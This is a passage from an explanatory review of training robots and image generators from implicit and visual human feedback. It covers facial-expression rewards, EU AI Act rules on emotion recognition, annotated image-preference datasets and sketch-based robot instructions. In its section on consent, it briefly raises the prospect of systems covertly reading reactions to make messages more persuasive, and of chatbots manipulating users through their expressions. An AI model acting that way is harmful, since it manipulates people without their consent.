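| Blood flow, watching a robot arm (Santaniello and colleagues) | F1 0.54 | F1 0.57 | F1 0.50 |
| Blood flow, watching Flappy Bird (Santaniello and colleagues) | F1 0.44 | F1 0.52 | F1 0.50 |

The camera networks scored well using only 5% of each viewer's data. But Parreira and colleagues picked that 5% at random from a single sitting, so many test moments came from the same videos as the training moments, sometimes a fraction of a second apart. A network could do this by recognising how someone held her head during one video, and it might do much worse a week later with a different robot and lighting. The fNIRS systems used 20% of each new person's data and still performed only slightly above chance.

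Personal calibration also needs some moments when the person's opinion is already known. Cui and colleagues used pay to create these moments, and Veeriah and colleagues had a user press a button. A home robot would have to ask its owner for explicit feedback before it could learn to read her implicit feedback, and again whenever her habits changed.

Differences between situations are harder to handle. The same woman may frown because the robot is about to spill coffee or because she is curious how it will get past the chair. Collecting more of her frowns won't help the network distinguish the two unless its input also includes what the robot is doing. EMPATHIC leaves that information out so that the mapping can transfer to other tasks, so it is open to this part of Barrett and colleagues' criticism. A network given that information would need examples from many more situations.

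Cui and colleagues also cite research that treats facial expressions as ways to influence other people rather than involuntary signs of an inner state. On that view, people have little reason to frown at a machine that never responds to frowns. This could explain the blank faces in the recipe conversations, but the participants may also not have cared about the mistakes.

### Unusual faces, acting and consent

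EMPATHIC's training data came from 17 people aged 18 to 28, most of them studying the same subject at one university. The network may get little usable information from a person with facial paralysis, and it may misread someone who grew up with different habits of expression. Misreading is harder to notice, because the robot keeps learning as if its readings were correct. Cui and colleagues warn that a learned mapping may work better for some groups than others, and that its output describes a reaction in context, not a trait of the person.

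Equipment can exclude people too. Parreira and colleagues dropped data from participants whose large earrings shook in front of the neckband camera. Systems that read brain signals don't require people to move or speak, but so far they transfer poorly to new people, and a headband is more of a burden than a webcam.

People who know that a machine responds to their faces can put on expressions to influence it. Cui and colleagues imagine a hospital robot that is learning to move through busy corridors without getting in the way. A visitor who scowls whenever it approaches could teach it to avoid a corridor where nurses need it. A robot's owner may also exaggerate a frown because the robot missed the last one, and a network trained on unposed faces may misjudge the exaggerated frown.

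People cannot consent to a system they don't know about, and a camera also records guests and children who have not agreed to it. Cui and colleagues obtained consent and explained the study fully afterwards. They warn that someone could secretly use the same method to record reactions to advertising or political messages, infer what people believe and make the messages more persuasive. Lee and colleagues raise a similar concern about chatbots that detect subtle expressions and use them to manipulate the user.

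Agreeing to take part in an experiment is also different from agreeing to have one's data published. The public fNIRS dataset pairs brain recordings with each moment of a game, and Santaniello and colleagues excluded two participants from their analysis because of technical problems or because they had not consented to the release of their neural data. People asked for the same consent by a household robot would have much less idea of what a recording might reveal in ten years.

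### What the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act regulates some of these systems. Article 3(39) defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system whose purpose is to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Biometric data include facial images and other data about physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, so the definition probably covers brain signals.

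Recital 18, which helps interpret the definition, lists satisfaction and amusement among its examples of emotions. It excludes physical states such as pain and tiredness. It also excludes the mere detection of obvious expressions and gestures, such as a smile, a raised voice or a hand movement, unless the system uses them to infer an emotion. A robot that stops when someone raises a hand would therefore normally fall outside the definition.

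A system like EMPATHIC is a harder case. It estimates from a person's face how pleased they are with a robot, which is very close to inferring satisfaction. Its developers could argue that it predicts a reward and never names an emotion. That argument answers much of Barrett and colleagues' criticism, but it may be of little help under the Act.

If the system does infer emotions, what the law requires depends on where people use it:

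- Article 5(1)(f) has banned such systems in workplaces and educational institutions since 2 February 2025, except for medical or safety reasons. A warehouse robot could not learn which route to take from the annoyance on workers' faces. A system that recognised a worker's fear in order to stop a dangerous machine might qualify for the safety exception.
- Article 50(3) has applied since 2 August 2026. Elsewhere, an organisation that uses emotion recognition must inform the people exposed to it and follow data protection law, with an exception for some criminal investigations. A care company that put such a robot in someone's home would have to tell her, and presumably her visitors.

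The Act also lists emotion recognition among its high-risk uses, but the additional duties for those uses do not yet apply. It exempts systems that exist only for scientific research, which would include most of the experiments described here. Someone who uses a system for purely personal purposes is not a "deployer" under the Act, so a person who bought a face-reading robot for her own kitchen would have no duty under Article 50(3) to warn a guest.

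Telling people that their reactions serve as feedback may change those reactions, as it seems to have done in Li and colleagues' museum experiment. Cui and colleagues revealed as little as they could so that participants would react naturally. But a company that trains a robot this way will have to sell it to customers who know it is reading their faces, and they may react differently from the people it was trained on.

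## Marks on images and choices between images, 2022 to 2026

Software can interpret a click on the better of two pictures more easily than a frown, because the person clicks on purpose and no statistical model is needed to tell which picture she chose. Developers of text-to-image models, which generate a picture from a written description called a prompt, have collected many such choices. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) describes several of these collections. Pick-a-Pic, a web application where people choose the better of two pictures, produced more than 500,000 examples. For ImageReward, people ranked several pictures at a time and also rated their quality.

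Developers use these choices much as they use choices between video clips. They train a reward model, which here scores a picture together with its prompt, and then train the generator to make pictures that score highly.

### What a choice leaves out

Suppose a person chooses between two pictures made from the prompt "a doctor talking to a patient". The first has warm evening light, but only the second gives the doctor the right number of fingers. Someone who picks the first may like the light, or may not have noticed the hands. She may also expect a doctor to be a man, and only the first picture shows a male doctor. Her click doesn't reveal which reason applied. The reward model learns to give high scores to features that chosen pictures tend to have and rejected ones lack. Over many clicks, accidental differences average out, but widely shared preferences remain, including those people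 would be embarrassed to defend.

Liang and colleagues' data give some idea of how much a choice between images leaves out. They compared scores from PickScore, a reward model trained on the choices in Pick-a-Pic, with people's ratings of separate qualities. The correlation was 0.35 for how well a picture matched its prompt, 0.13 for beauty and 0.01 for plausibility, meaning freedom from flaws such as extra fingers. The comparison puts PickScore at a disadvantage, because it was trained to compare two pictures made from the same prompt and was used here to rate pictures made from different ones. But even if a model predicted people's choices perfectly, a developer could not tell from its predictions whether a picture lost because of its hands or its light.

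### Marking the faults

Liang and colleagues therefore asked people to show what was wrong. They took about 18,000 pictures from Pick-a-Pic, most of them photorealistic, and called the result RichHF-18K. For each picture, an annotator read the prompt and then

- clicked on places that looked implausible, such as a distorted face or a floating lamp;
- clicked on places that did not match the prompt;
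- clicked on the words in the prompt that the picture had got wrong or left out;
- rated the picture from 1 to 5 for plausibility, match with the prompt, beauty and overall quality.

Each click marked a disk with a radius of one twentieth of the picture's height, so a few clicks could cover a whole arm. Three people annotated every picture, and the software averaged their disks into a heat map that was brightest where all three had clicked. Together, the 27 annotators worked for about 3,000 hours, or a little over three minutes per person on each picture.

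All three annotators gave the same score for about 25% of the pictures, and for about 85% their scores differed by no more than one point. These figures don't measure how often the annotators clicked on the same spot.

Marks can also be ambiguous. If the prompt asks for a cat and the picture has none, annotators have nowhere to click, so the guidelines told them to mark only the word "cat". Annotators also marked faces and hands more often than the researchers thought necessary, and the researchers repeatedly told them to be less picky. This made the marks more consistent, but it may also have removed real information, because a badly drawn hand probably spoils a portrait more than a badly drawn shrub does, and the extra marks may have reflected that.

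Liang and colleagues then trained a model to predict the heat maps, ratings and marked words for new pictures. The model was better at finding implausible places than places that did not match the prompt. It was weakest at predicting the marked words. It found about 34% of the words that people had marked, and about 61% of the words it marked matched theirs. For the prompt "Two cats watering roses in a greenhouse", people marked "two", "watering" and "greenhouse", and the model missed "watering".

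### From marks to better pictures

The predictions can guide a repair. The software turns the heat map into a mask, and a generator redraws only the masked area several times. The model then picks the version with the highest predicted plausibility. Liang and colleagues show convincing examples but report no success rate.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether the predicted scores could improve a generator. A generator called Muse made eight pictures for each of 12,564 prompts. The researchers kept the picture with the highest predicted plausibility from each eight, if its score was high enough, and trained Muse further on those pictures. Six people then compared pictures from the old and new versions for 100 other prompts, without knowing which was which. They found the new version more plausible in 52% of comparisons, the old one in 17%, and no real difference in 31%. Muse works differently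 from the generators that made the pictures in RichHF-18K, so the learned judgements carried over to a new kind of system. But this training used only the plausibility scores, so the result doesn't show that clicking on faults teaches a generator more than rating pictures does.

Later work used the same annotations. *HEIE* (2024) adds written explanations to the heat maps of implausible places. *ImageDoctor* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) trained a model that first draws boxes around suspicious areas, then describes what is wrong, and finally gives its scores and heat maps. The table compares the predictions with human judgements, where a correlation of 1 is a perfect match. The last two rows include only pictures on which people had marked something.

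| Human judgement | PickScore | Liang and colleagues | Guo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausibility score | 0.010 | 0.693 | 0.727 |
| Beauty score | 0.131 | 0.600 | 0.681 |
| Score for match with prompt | 0.346 | 0.474 | 0.808 |
| Overall score | 0.202 | 0.580 | 0.745 |
| Heat map of implausible places | – | 0.556 | 0.571 |
| Heat map of mismatches with prompt | – | 0.212 | 0.225 |

The newer model is much better at predicting how well people think a picture matches its prompt, but hardly better at predicting where they will click on a mismatch. This fits Liang and colleagues' earlier suspicion that the marks for mismatches were noisy.

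The annotators clicked on areas of the pictures but never wrote down why. To teach their model to give reasons, Guo and colleagues showed Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash the pictures with the marked areas circled, together with the human scores, and had it write an explanation. The reasons are therefore Gemini's guesses about what the annotators had in mind.

Guo and colleagues also used the heat maps as rewards for training a generator. In the method they started from, the generator makes a group of pictures for one prompt, and training makes the above-average ones more likely. Suppose the average score is 0.7, and a picture with a six-fingered hand scores 0.8. Training then reinforces the whole picture, including the hand. In the new method, every pixel has its own reward:

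reward at a pixel = score of the whole picture + local reward from the heat maps

If the heat map subtracts 0.3 at the hand, the pixels there get 0.5. This is below the average, so training discourages the hand while reinforcing the rest of the picture. The comparison is crude because the other pictures may have something else in the same place, such as a sleeve or a wall.

On ImageReward's scale, the generator scored 0.818 before training, 1.002 after training with PickScore, 1.029 with the new model's scores alone and 1.100 with the heat maps as well. The rise from 1.002 to 1.100 is the 10% improvement that Guo and colleagues claim over rewards with a single score. On their two other measures, the gain over PickScore was 2–3%. Training with PickScore slightly lowered a measure of how well pictures match their prompts, from 0.951 to 0.941, while training with the heat maps raised it to 0.969.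 All three measures are automatic, though ImageReward was trained on people's rankings. Whether people would prefer the pictures made with heat maps has not been tested.

### Residents choose what to judge

The annotators of RichHF-18K looked for kinds of fault that researchers had defined in advance, whereas a project in Montreal let residents choose the criteria. For *LIVS* (Local Intersectional Visual Spaces), Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) worked for two years with 30 community organisations, including a Congolese community centre, an LGBTQ+ centre and several women's groups. The team wanted an image generator that could help residents picture changes to their streets and parks. "Intersectional" refers to the way identities overlap, as for someone who is both disabled and a member of an ethnic minority.

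In six workshops, 28 participants looked at pairs of pictures of existing public spaces and described their reactions. This gave 634 concepts, from lighting to signs in several languages. These were merged into 35, which participants ranked and refined into six criteria.

| Criterion | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Accessibility | Ramps, lifts, clear signs and surfaces for people of all abilities |
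| Safety | Freedom from crime, hazards and harassment |
| Comfort | Seats, shade, cleanliness, and protection from noise and bad weather |
| Invitingness | Greenery, open layouts and other things that make people want to stay |
| Inclusivity | No design that shuts people out, and support for cultural and religious needs |
| Diversity | Different groups of people and a range of possible uses |

Several of these are values in the sense used here, since residents considered them important across many places. Residents expressed them in words while talking about pictures. The comparisons that followed were about preferences between two particular pictures, based on which did better on a criterion.

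Residents, computer scientists and architects wrote 440 prompts together, and a language model added about 2,910. The image generator Stable Diffusion XL made up to 20 pictures for each prompt, and software kept the four that differed most. Eighteen people then compared pairs of pictures. They rated each pair on three of six criteria, picked at random, using a slider for each criterion that ran from −1 (left picture much better) to +1 (right picture much better). Pilot users had found six sliders at once too difficult. The dataset has 37,710 comparisons covering 13,462 pictures.

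### What training did with their judgements

Mushkani and colleagues trained the generator with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. It adjusts the generator to make the chosen picture more likely and the rejected one less likely, compared with the original generator:

shift of a picture = log(new probability) − log(old probability)

loss = −log σ(k × (shift of chosen picture − shift of rejected picture))

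Here σ is the function that turns any number into a probability, and k is a constant. The loss shrinks as the chosen picture gains more than the rejected one. This is the Bradley–Terry model again, with the shift in place of a reward.

The formula needs one winner and one loser, but residents had moved up to three sliders. Mushkani and colleagues reduced each slider to "left" or "right" and took a majority vote. Suppose a resident sets safety to −0.2, comfort to −0.1 and inclusivity to +0.9. Her average of +0.2 favours the right picture, but the left wins the vote two to one. The generator then learns to move away from the right picture, even though she strongly preferred it for inclusivity and only slightly preferred the left for safety and comfort.

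Training also excluded neutral ratings. Inclusivity received the most neutral ratings and the fewest clear preferences, because participants found it more subjective, while comfort and invitingness received many clear preferences. The criteria that are easiest to see in a picture therefore had the most influence on the generator.

Participants later used a slider to compare pictures from the trained and original generators. They preferred the trained generator's picture in 700 comparisons and the original's in 300, and left the slider at neutral in about 1,100, or about half. (*LIVS* gives the total as 2,200, but these counts add up to 2,100, the figure in Mushkani's 2026 dissertation, *The urban right to AI*.) When participants had a preference, they chose the trained generator 70% of the time, so the training had some effect.

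The improvement was larger for comfort and invitingness than for inclusivity and diversity. The trained generator drew clearer paths and more places to sit, but it did not reliably draw ramps, textured paving for blind people or signs in several languages. In one example, Mushkani and colleagues prompted a version trained only on the accessibility judgements for a shopping mall with ramps, and it added more stairs.

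### Disagreement and neutral answers

In a separate analysis, Mushkani and colleagues compared how different groups scored pictures from the original generator. Participants with limited mobility typically gave lower scores for accessibility and safety than others. Some of them were also more likely to prefer the trained generator, though one disabled participant preferred it by a smaller margin than most people. No single characteristic, such as age or disability, explained people's preferences. With only 18 annotators, a group defined by two characteristics may contain just one or two people, so more people would need to be asked before these differences could be treated as findings about the groups.

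Two participants who joined after the workshops had no preference between the generators. Mushkani and colleagues suggest that people who had missed the discussions saw the criteria differently. If so, the generator learned what the criteria had come to mean to the workshop participants, and another group of Montrealers might see less improvement.

The neutral ratings are hard to interpret because people were instructed to centre the slider both when the pictures were equally good and when neither was good. A wheelchair user who sees two flights of stairs therefore gives the same answer as one who sees two ramps. People were also instructed to ignore people and animals in the pictures, although the published definition of diversity includes the representation of different groups. That instruction may have contributed to the many neutral ratings for diversity.

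In his dissertation, Mushkani argues that cities should treat neutral answers as a sign that a question needs discussion, instead of forcing them into training. This is sensible where residents are undecided. It would be less helpful where they were neutral because the generator had failed to draw what they wanted, such as a ramp, since more discussion would not fix the images.

In *Towards Ethical Multimodal Systems*, Roger, Aïmeur and Rish (2023) dealt with unclear judgements differently. Volunteers voted on whether a model's answers to questions about pictures were ethical, unethical or unclear. After a first round, the researchers set aside the examples that most voters had found unclear and continued with 789 others. They also used test questions to check that voters had what they call a generally approved ethical vision. Both steps made the data cleaner but removed some of the disagreement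 that Mushkani wants cities to keep. A classifier trained on the votes and given both picture and text agreed with the majority 55% of the time, only a little better than always answering "unethical", which would match about 49% of the full set. The volunteers did not use pictures to express anything themselves.

### Using pictures to say what matters

In *Co-Constructing Alignment*, Arzberger, Liscio and colleagues (2026) had people express themselves through pictures. They argue that values are often tacit, guiding what people do without being easy to put into words, and that chat interfaces make them harder to express because users have to type everything. Twelve people who used language models for research kept a two-week diary of moments when the model's behaviour felt wrong. In workshops, they discussed which values had been at risk, such as research integrity or sustainability, and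 then chose from a set of abstract and concrete pictures as metaphors for how they would like to respond.

The pictures helped people think and talk about the problem. The workshops produced ideas for designing interfaces rather than data for training a model. Pictures used as metaphors would be hard to train on, because only the person who chose a picture can say what it means. A photograph of a bridge, for example, could stand for cooperation, distance or wanting to get past the model altogether.

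Street Review, another project in Mushkani's dissertation, connects pictures and values more directly. Residents rated and ranked pictures of Montreal streets on criteria such as inclusivity and accessibility, and a model learned from their ratings. It then predicted ratings for about 45,000 street-view images to produce maps of the whole city, including predictions of how different groups would judge each place. In one study, 28 residents also discussed their ratings in small groups. They came to agree more on some criteria but still disagreed on others. They agreed more on some easily visible qualities than on social ones such as inclusivity.

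Photographs of real streets avoid the mistakes of an image generator. But Mushkani notes that poor image quality and the limits of what a picture can show still restrict what a city can learn from them. A bench beside a motorway, for example, can look comfortable in a photograph because the picture doesn't capture the traffic noise.

### What a picture shows and what comes with it

Zhong and Obrist (2025), in *Envision Human-AI Perceptual Alignment from a Multimodal Interaction Perspective*, argue that work on AI alignment has paid too little attention to how systems interpret what people see, hear, feel and smell. One of their examples is a system that helps someone choose clothes with the texture and warmth they like. A person may recognise the right wool by touch but have no words for it beyond "soft" and "not itchy". This is a good argument for using richer signals than words or pictures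 alone. A photograph shows the colour of a scarf better than a description would, but it doesn't show how the scarf feels against the skin.

In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) argue that an AI system must share people's concepts before it can share their values. They describe young children who believe that a tall, narrow glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after seeing someone pour the same amount into both. A child and an adult may both want to share the juice fairly and still disagree about who has more. The mall with extra stairs may be a similar case, in which residents knew what accessibility meant but training had not given the generator a matching concept.

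Pictures might help to build such shared concepts. Rane and colleagues see models that link words to images as a first step, because the word "apple" then connects to something visible. But they also describe a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, which shows that pointing does not settle what a word means. A linguist hears someone say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit in the grass. From everything the linguist observes, the word could mean "rabbit", a part of the rabbit or a moment in its life.

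The main objection to stating values through pictures is therefore that a picture doesn't show why someone chose it. A photograph of a pleasant square, chosen for its benches, also shows the season, the paving and the people who happened to be there. Rane and colleagues mention an image classifier that learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them. If residents who want ramps happen to pick sunnier pictures, a generator could similarly learn to draw sunshine.

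The Montreal project's software picked the four pictures for each prompt that differed most, which made choosing easier for residents but gave each choice more possible explanations. The scene edits that Ngui and colleagues collected for robots are easier to interpret, because the person changes one object and leaves everything else alone. An image generator could similarly redraw one masked area of a street, once with a ramp and once with steps. A resident's choice between the two pictures would then be much better evidence of their views on ramps.

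Defenders of pictures can reply that words are too vague, even if pictures are too specific. "A comfortable square", for example, could describe almost any design. Mushkani and colleagues combined words and pictures by naming a criterion beside each slider, so that each choice was evidence about a particular quality, such as safety or comfort, until the majority vote merged the criteria. A mark on the picture could also show which part of it mattered.

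Using generated pictures also limits what people can choose. Mushkani and colleagues warn that image generators tend to reproduce patterns from their worldwide training data and can miss local culture. Some of the pictures in the annotation sessions contained biases or errors, so the team revised its procedure. In Jeon and colleagues' terms, the resident's choice set contains only what the generator can draw. If it never draws a usable ramp, she cannot ask for one by choosing between pictures. She would have to describe the ramp in writing, bring a photograph or draw it herself.

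## Sketches as instructions to robots and design tools, 2023 to 2026

A person who draws can go beyond the options a system offers. She can specify how a robot arm should move by drawing its path around a laptop on a photograph of a table. Or she can draw the table as it should look afterwards, with the cup on one side and the laptop on the other, and leave the movement to the robot. Both drawings are instructions for what the robot should do next, unlike a reward sketch.

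To learn to follow drawings, a robot needs thousands of recorded movements, each paired with a matching drawing. Making all the drawings by hand would take far too long, so researchers at Google DeepMind and several partner institutions had software make them from existing recordings.

### Drawing the path

*RT-Trajectory* (Gu, Kirmani and colleagues, 2023) started with about 73,000 recordings of people steering a robot through kitchen tasks by remote control. For each recording, software used the gripper's recorded positions to calculate where it would appear in the camera image, then joined those points into a curve on a blank image. The amount of red in the curve increases with time to show the direction of movement. In one version, the amount of green shows the gripper's height. A green circle marks where the gripper closed on an object, and a blue circle marks where it let go.

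Gu and colleagues then trained a policy to reproduce the recorded movements from the camera images and these curves, without written instructions. When the robot is in use, a person draws the curve with a mouse on the robot's current camera image and clicks where the gripper should close or open. They can also enter heights for a few points, and the software fills in the heights between them.

The researchers tested the robot on seven kinds of task that were not in the recordings. They compared its results with those of two policies that followed written commands, RT-1 and RT-2, and one that received a photograph of the desired result. RT-2 had also learned from questions and answers about images from the internet. The table gives success rates for five of the tasks and for all seven together.

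| Task | Path with heights | Path without heights | Words (RT-1) | Words (RT-2) | Photograph of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put fruit in a container | 75% | 75% | 0% | 33% | 8% |
| Fold a towel | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Put an object in an empty slot in a drawer | 67% | 92% | 42% | 17% | 42% |
| Pick up an object from a chair | 38% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Turn an office chair | 70% | 0% | 17% | 0% | 50% |
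| All seven tasks | 67% | 50% | 17% | 11% | 26% |

Heights helped most with the two chair tasks. In a camera image, a line towards the top edge can mean "lift this" or "push this further away". Gu and colleagues show a case where, given the same line, the version with heights lifted an object and the version without them pushed it further away.

Gu and colleagues chose the drawings used for the overall 67% success rate before the test. For each scene, they tried different drawings on a separately trained copy of the policy and saved the first one that worked, or the last one if none did. They don't describe a similar search for better wordings. An ordinary user with one try would probably succeed less often.

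The robot recordings in this 2023 experiment covered only eight kinds of command, such as "move X near Y", so the words "fold towel" were new to the robot, although the arm movement resembled ones it had learned. The experiment is good evidence that a drawn path lets a robot reuse familiar movements for an unfamiliar task, but much weaker evidence of how a current robot would respond to a spoken request.

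### Drawing the result

*RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) used drawings of the end state. The researchers took the last frame of each of about 80,000 similar kitchen recordings as a picture of the result. One person traced 500 of these frames by hand, leaving out the robot's arm. The researchers used the tracings to adapt a neural network that turns photographs into line drawings, then used it to draw the results of all the recordings. They trained the policy on a mix of these line drawings, coloured drawings, automatically detected outlines and the original photographs, so that it would accept drawings with different amounts of detail.

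The RT-Sketch paper compares its policy with RT-1, which received instructions in words, and with a policy of the same design that received a photograph of the desired result. It reports how far, in pixels, the moved object ended up from its place in a photograph of the goal, and how 62 people rated the results, but it does not report success rates.

| Situation | Words | Drawing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
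| Move one object near another | 5.43 | 3.49 | 3.89 |
| Stand a can or bottle upright | 7.84 | 5.08 | 4.18 |
| Move one object near another, with 5–9 extra objects on the table | – | 4.78 | 7.95 |
| Carry out an ambiguous command | 8.03 | 4.45 | – |

The second row shows a weakness of this measure. With a drawing or a photograph, the robot usually put the can in the right place but left it lying on its side. With words, it stood the can up in the wrong place. The pixel error is therefore lower for the robot that failed at the task, and the people who rated the videos marked RT-Sketch down for leaving the can on its side.

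When there were extra objects, the policy that worked from photographs often picked up the wrong thing. It kept grasping and putting down objects in 67% of attempts, compared with 13% for the policy that worked from drawings. A photograph of the goal includes every detail of the scene, relevant or not. Drawing only a can and an apple also shows that the other things on the table don't matter for this task, which neither a photograph nor a push on the arm can show.

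For the last row, Sundaresan and colleagues used 15 scenes. In some, the command was "move apple near orange" and there were several oranges. In others, the command included a clue, as in "move left apple near orange", or was as vague as "complete the rainbow". Drawings did far better than these commands, but the commands were given to RT-1, whose training had not included words such as "left", so it could make little use of the most obvious way to clear up the confusion.

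In most of the tests, the annotator traced over a photograph of the finished scene. Someone at home who wants a table laid wouldn't have such a photograph, although she could trace the current view and draw the moved objects by eye. When the annotator instead drew freehand beside a photograph, average ratings fell from nearly 7 to about 4 on a seven-point scale. Traced drawings by six other people worked about as well as the original annotator's.

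### From a flat drawing to movement in space

A point on a single picture doesn't determine a point in the room. Suppose a camera hangs 100 cm above the centre of a table and looks straight down. Any point in its picture corresponds to a ray, a straight line that starts at the camera:

position = camera position + depth × direction

One such ray is (0, 0, 100) + depth × (0.2, 0, −1), where the coordinates are centimetres to the right, away from the viewer and upwards. At a depth of 100, it reaches the table 20 cm to the right of the centre. At a depth of 50, it is 10 cm to the right and 50 cm above the table. A person who marks the corresponding point in the picture could mean either place or anywhere between them.

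A second camera resolves the ambiguity. If it stands 100 cm in front of the table's centre and 20 cm above the surface, and the person marks a point on the ray (0, −100, 20) + depth × (0.16, 1, 0), this ray meets the first camera's ray only at (16, 0, 20). The gripper should therefore go 16 cm to the right of the centre and 20 cm above the table.

*Sketch-to-Skill* (2025) turns drawings on pictures from two such viewpoints into training material for a robot. The robot first learns to imitate the drawn movements, then improves by trial and error, still guided by the drawings. It reached about 96% of the performance of a robot that had started from high-quality remote-control demonstrations, and outperformed a robot that had learned by trial and error alone by about 170%. This makes drawing an easier substitute for demonstrations, which require a person to steer the robot.

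In Barron, Dong and colleagues (2025), *Cross-Modal Instructions for Robot Motion Generation*, an AI model draws the lines in the two pictures. The person only marks up one example picture with arrows and handwritten notes, and the example can come from a different scene. Their system, CrossInstruct, then works as follows:

1. OpenAI's o3, a general vision-language model, reads the marked-up example and two pictures of the new scene, and lists the places that matter, such as the rim of a basketball hoop.
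2. Molmo, a smaller model trained to point at things in images, finds the pixels for each place.
3. With these pixels, o3 draws a path on each of the two pictures.
4. Software combines the two paths into one path in space. The rays seldom meet exactly, so it treats each drawn point as a small blurred spot and looks for the region where the two beams overlap.
5. o3 adds the angle of the gripper and the moments when it should open and close.

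The researchers gave CrossInstruct one marked-up example for each of eight simulated tasks and ran each task 20 times in new arrangements. Success rates ranged from 25% for putting a block on a peg to 100% for throwing away rubbish. Without the pointing model in step 2, they ranged from 0% to 45%, because o3 interpreted the task correctly but often drew a path that stopped short of the button or the ball. On a real arm, CrossInstruct put cups on plates of the same colour and followed the note "repeat 3x" while sawing a block.

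Barron and colleagues did not run a user study or test a version that received the notes without the arrows, so it is unclear how much of the instruction the drawing conveyed. A written description of the cup task might have worked just as well.

### Thirty-two people direct a cleaning robot

*AnyUser* (Yang, Tan and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of depth by keeping to surfaces. A user draws on a photograph of a floor or a table and can add a short written note. The software splits the line wherever it turns by more than 30 degrees or a piece gets longer than about half a metre. For each piece, a network uses its shape, the part of the photograph it crosses and the note to select one of seven actions: go forward, turn by 45 or 90 degrees in either direction, look underneath something, or cover an area in a zigzag. The robot uses its own cameras and distance sensors to handle obstacles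 along the way.

In tests on a large collection of household scenes, AnyUser carried out about 84% of individual steps correctly. It completed 75% of tasks whose drawings had at most two corners, but only 47% of those with six or more. Small errors added up, and 58% of the failures in long tasks occurred in the last third of the path. Yang and colleagues describe the error bars on their charts as simulated, so they don't measure how much these results would vary.

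They then invited 32 people to direct two real robots in a laboratory that resembled a home. After a short tutorial, participants had to get a mobile robot to mop the floor around a table and a robot arm to wipe part of a table without touching a cup.

| Group | People | Time to give an instruction | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 65 to 80 | 10 | 63 seconds | 90.0% |
| Drawing only, no words | 8 | 55 seconds | 93.8% |
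| Little experience with technology | 7 | 68 seconds | 85.7% |
| Comparison group | 7 | 50 seconds | 96.4% |

The groups are too small for the differences between them to mean much, but most people in every group could make themselves understood after very little practice. Everyone in the second group could speak, but the researchers had asked them not to, to simulate conditions such as aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke. People with aphasia may also have a weak hand, so the study is only a first sign that drawing would help them.

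Yang and colleagues also write that 92% of older participants could specify a cleaning task within three attempts, compared with 48% using a menu-based tablet interface. But the user study they describe had no group that used menus.

### When a drawing has several meanings

A circle around a cup can mean "wipe here" or "keep away from here". An arrow can show the path of a hand or the direction in which an object should slide. Even if a system guesses the meaning of the mark correctly, it must still work out what the mark refers to. Yang and colleagues examined a sample of AnyUser's failures on long tasks and found that a little over half came from linking the drawing to the wrong part of the scene or from misperceiving the scene itself. RT-Sketch fairly often moved the wrong object to the right place, perhaps because some of the automatically generated drawings it was trained on contained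 details that were not in the photographs.

Designers who use drawings to direct software face the same ambiguity, but mistakes are easier for them to correct. Image generators with a tool such as ControlNet can turn a line drawing into a realistic picture, and they fill in whatever the drawing leaves out. Sundaresan and colleagues decided against using them to convert sketches into goal photographs for a robot, partly because the generators add things that nobody drew. A designer can see such an addition on her screen and remove it, whereas a robot might search for the added object on the table. In a 24-participant study of sketched storyboards for motion graphics, presented at the human–computer interaction conference CHI in 2026, users still had to clarify what they meant because sketches were ambiguous.

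One remedy is to add words to the drawing. Writing "avoid" beside the circled cup rules out wiping it, and "repeat 3x" is easier to write than to draw. In AnyUser's tests, though, adding the user's words raised the share of completed tasks only from 59.4% to 60.9%. Either the drawings were usually clear enough without the words, or the network made little use of them.

A robot could also ask the user what a sketch means, but RT-Trajectory, RT-Sketch, CrossInstruct and AnyUser have no step for this, so the user discovers a misunderstanding only when the robot makes a mistake. Gu and colleagues suggest that she then draw a different line. For example, to get an apple onto the top level of a stand, she can draw a path that rises well above that level before coming down. This works, but she has to learn how the robot interprets lines.

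*Action-Sketcher* (Tan, Co and colleagues, 2026) presents a vision-language-action model, a large model that takes images and instructions and outputs robot actions. The model draws its plan on the robot's camera view before it acts. Given an instruction such as "Clean the objects on the table", it chooses the next step and draws boxes around the objects it will handle, points where it will touch them, and arrows to show how it will move or turn them. To pour tea, it might mark the pot's handle as the place to grip and draw an arrow from the spout to the cup.

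The part of the model that produces the movements receives this marked picture as input, so a person who moves the arrow to another cup changes the plan itself. The model draws one step at a time and can replan when a step is finished, something goes wrong or a person intervenes. The design supports Tan and colleagues' claim that people can read, approve or change the plan before the robot moves.

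The reported results on long tasks are better, both in simulation and on real robots. But such drawings could improve a robot's performance even if nobody looked at them, so the improvement alone is not evidence that people catch bad plans. Some errors would be hard to catch. In a single camera view, for example, an arrow that ends above a cup looks the same as one that ends behind it. The marks also show where and how the robot will act, but not what it has understood about the task's purpose.

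### Do better language models make drawing unnecessary?

The case for relying on words has become much stronger since RT-Trajectory. If a robot doesn't understand "left", developers can train it to. Current models can identify which orange a person means from a picture of the room, and ask when the request is unclear. They can also draw the robot's path. In 2023, Gu and colleagues had GPT-4 write code that produced a path from a written instruction and a list of the objects in view. Their robot followed these paths to pick up objects in 89% of attempts and to open a drawer in 60%, though it had already practised both tasks. If a person can say "keep the cup well away from the laptop" and the model draws a suitable line, she doesn't need to draw one. Speaking doesn't require a screen or a steady hand. Words can also express conditions and reasons, such as "only while the cup is full", that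 have no obvious equivalent in a drawing.

Three of the experiments above compared drawings against words alone, or against words and a photograph. Drawings produced better results in all three, but each comparison put the words at a disadvantage.

| Experiment | With a drawing | With words instead | What held the words back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | 67% success | 17% (RT-1), 11% (RT-2) | The robot recordings covered only eight kinds of command |
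| Sundaresan and colleagues, ambiguous commands | 4.45 pixels of error | 8.03 pixels of error | RT-1 had not learned words such as "left" |
| Yang and colleagues | 59.4% of tasks completed | 32.1% of tasks completed | The words were short notes meant to accompany a drawing |

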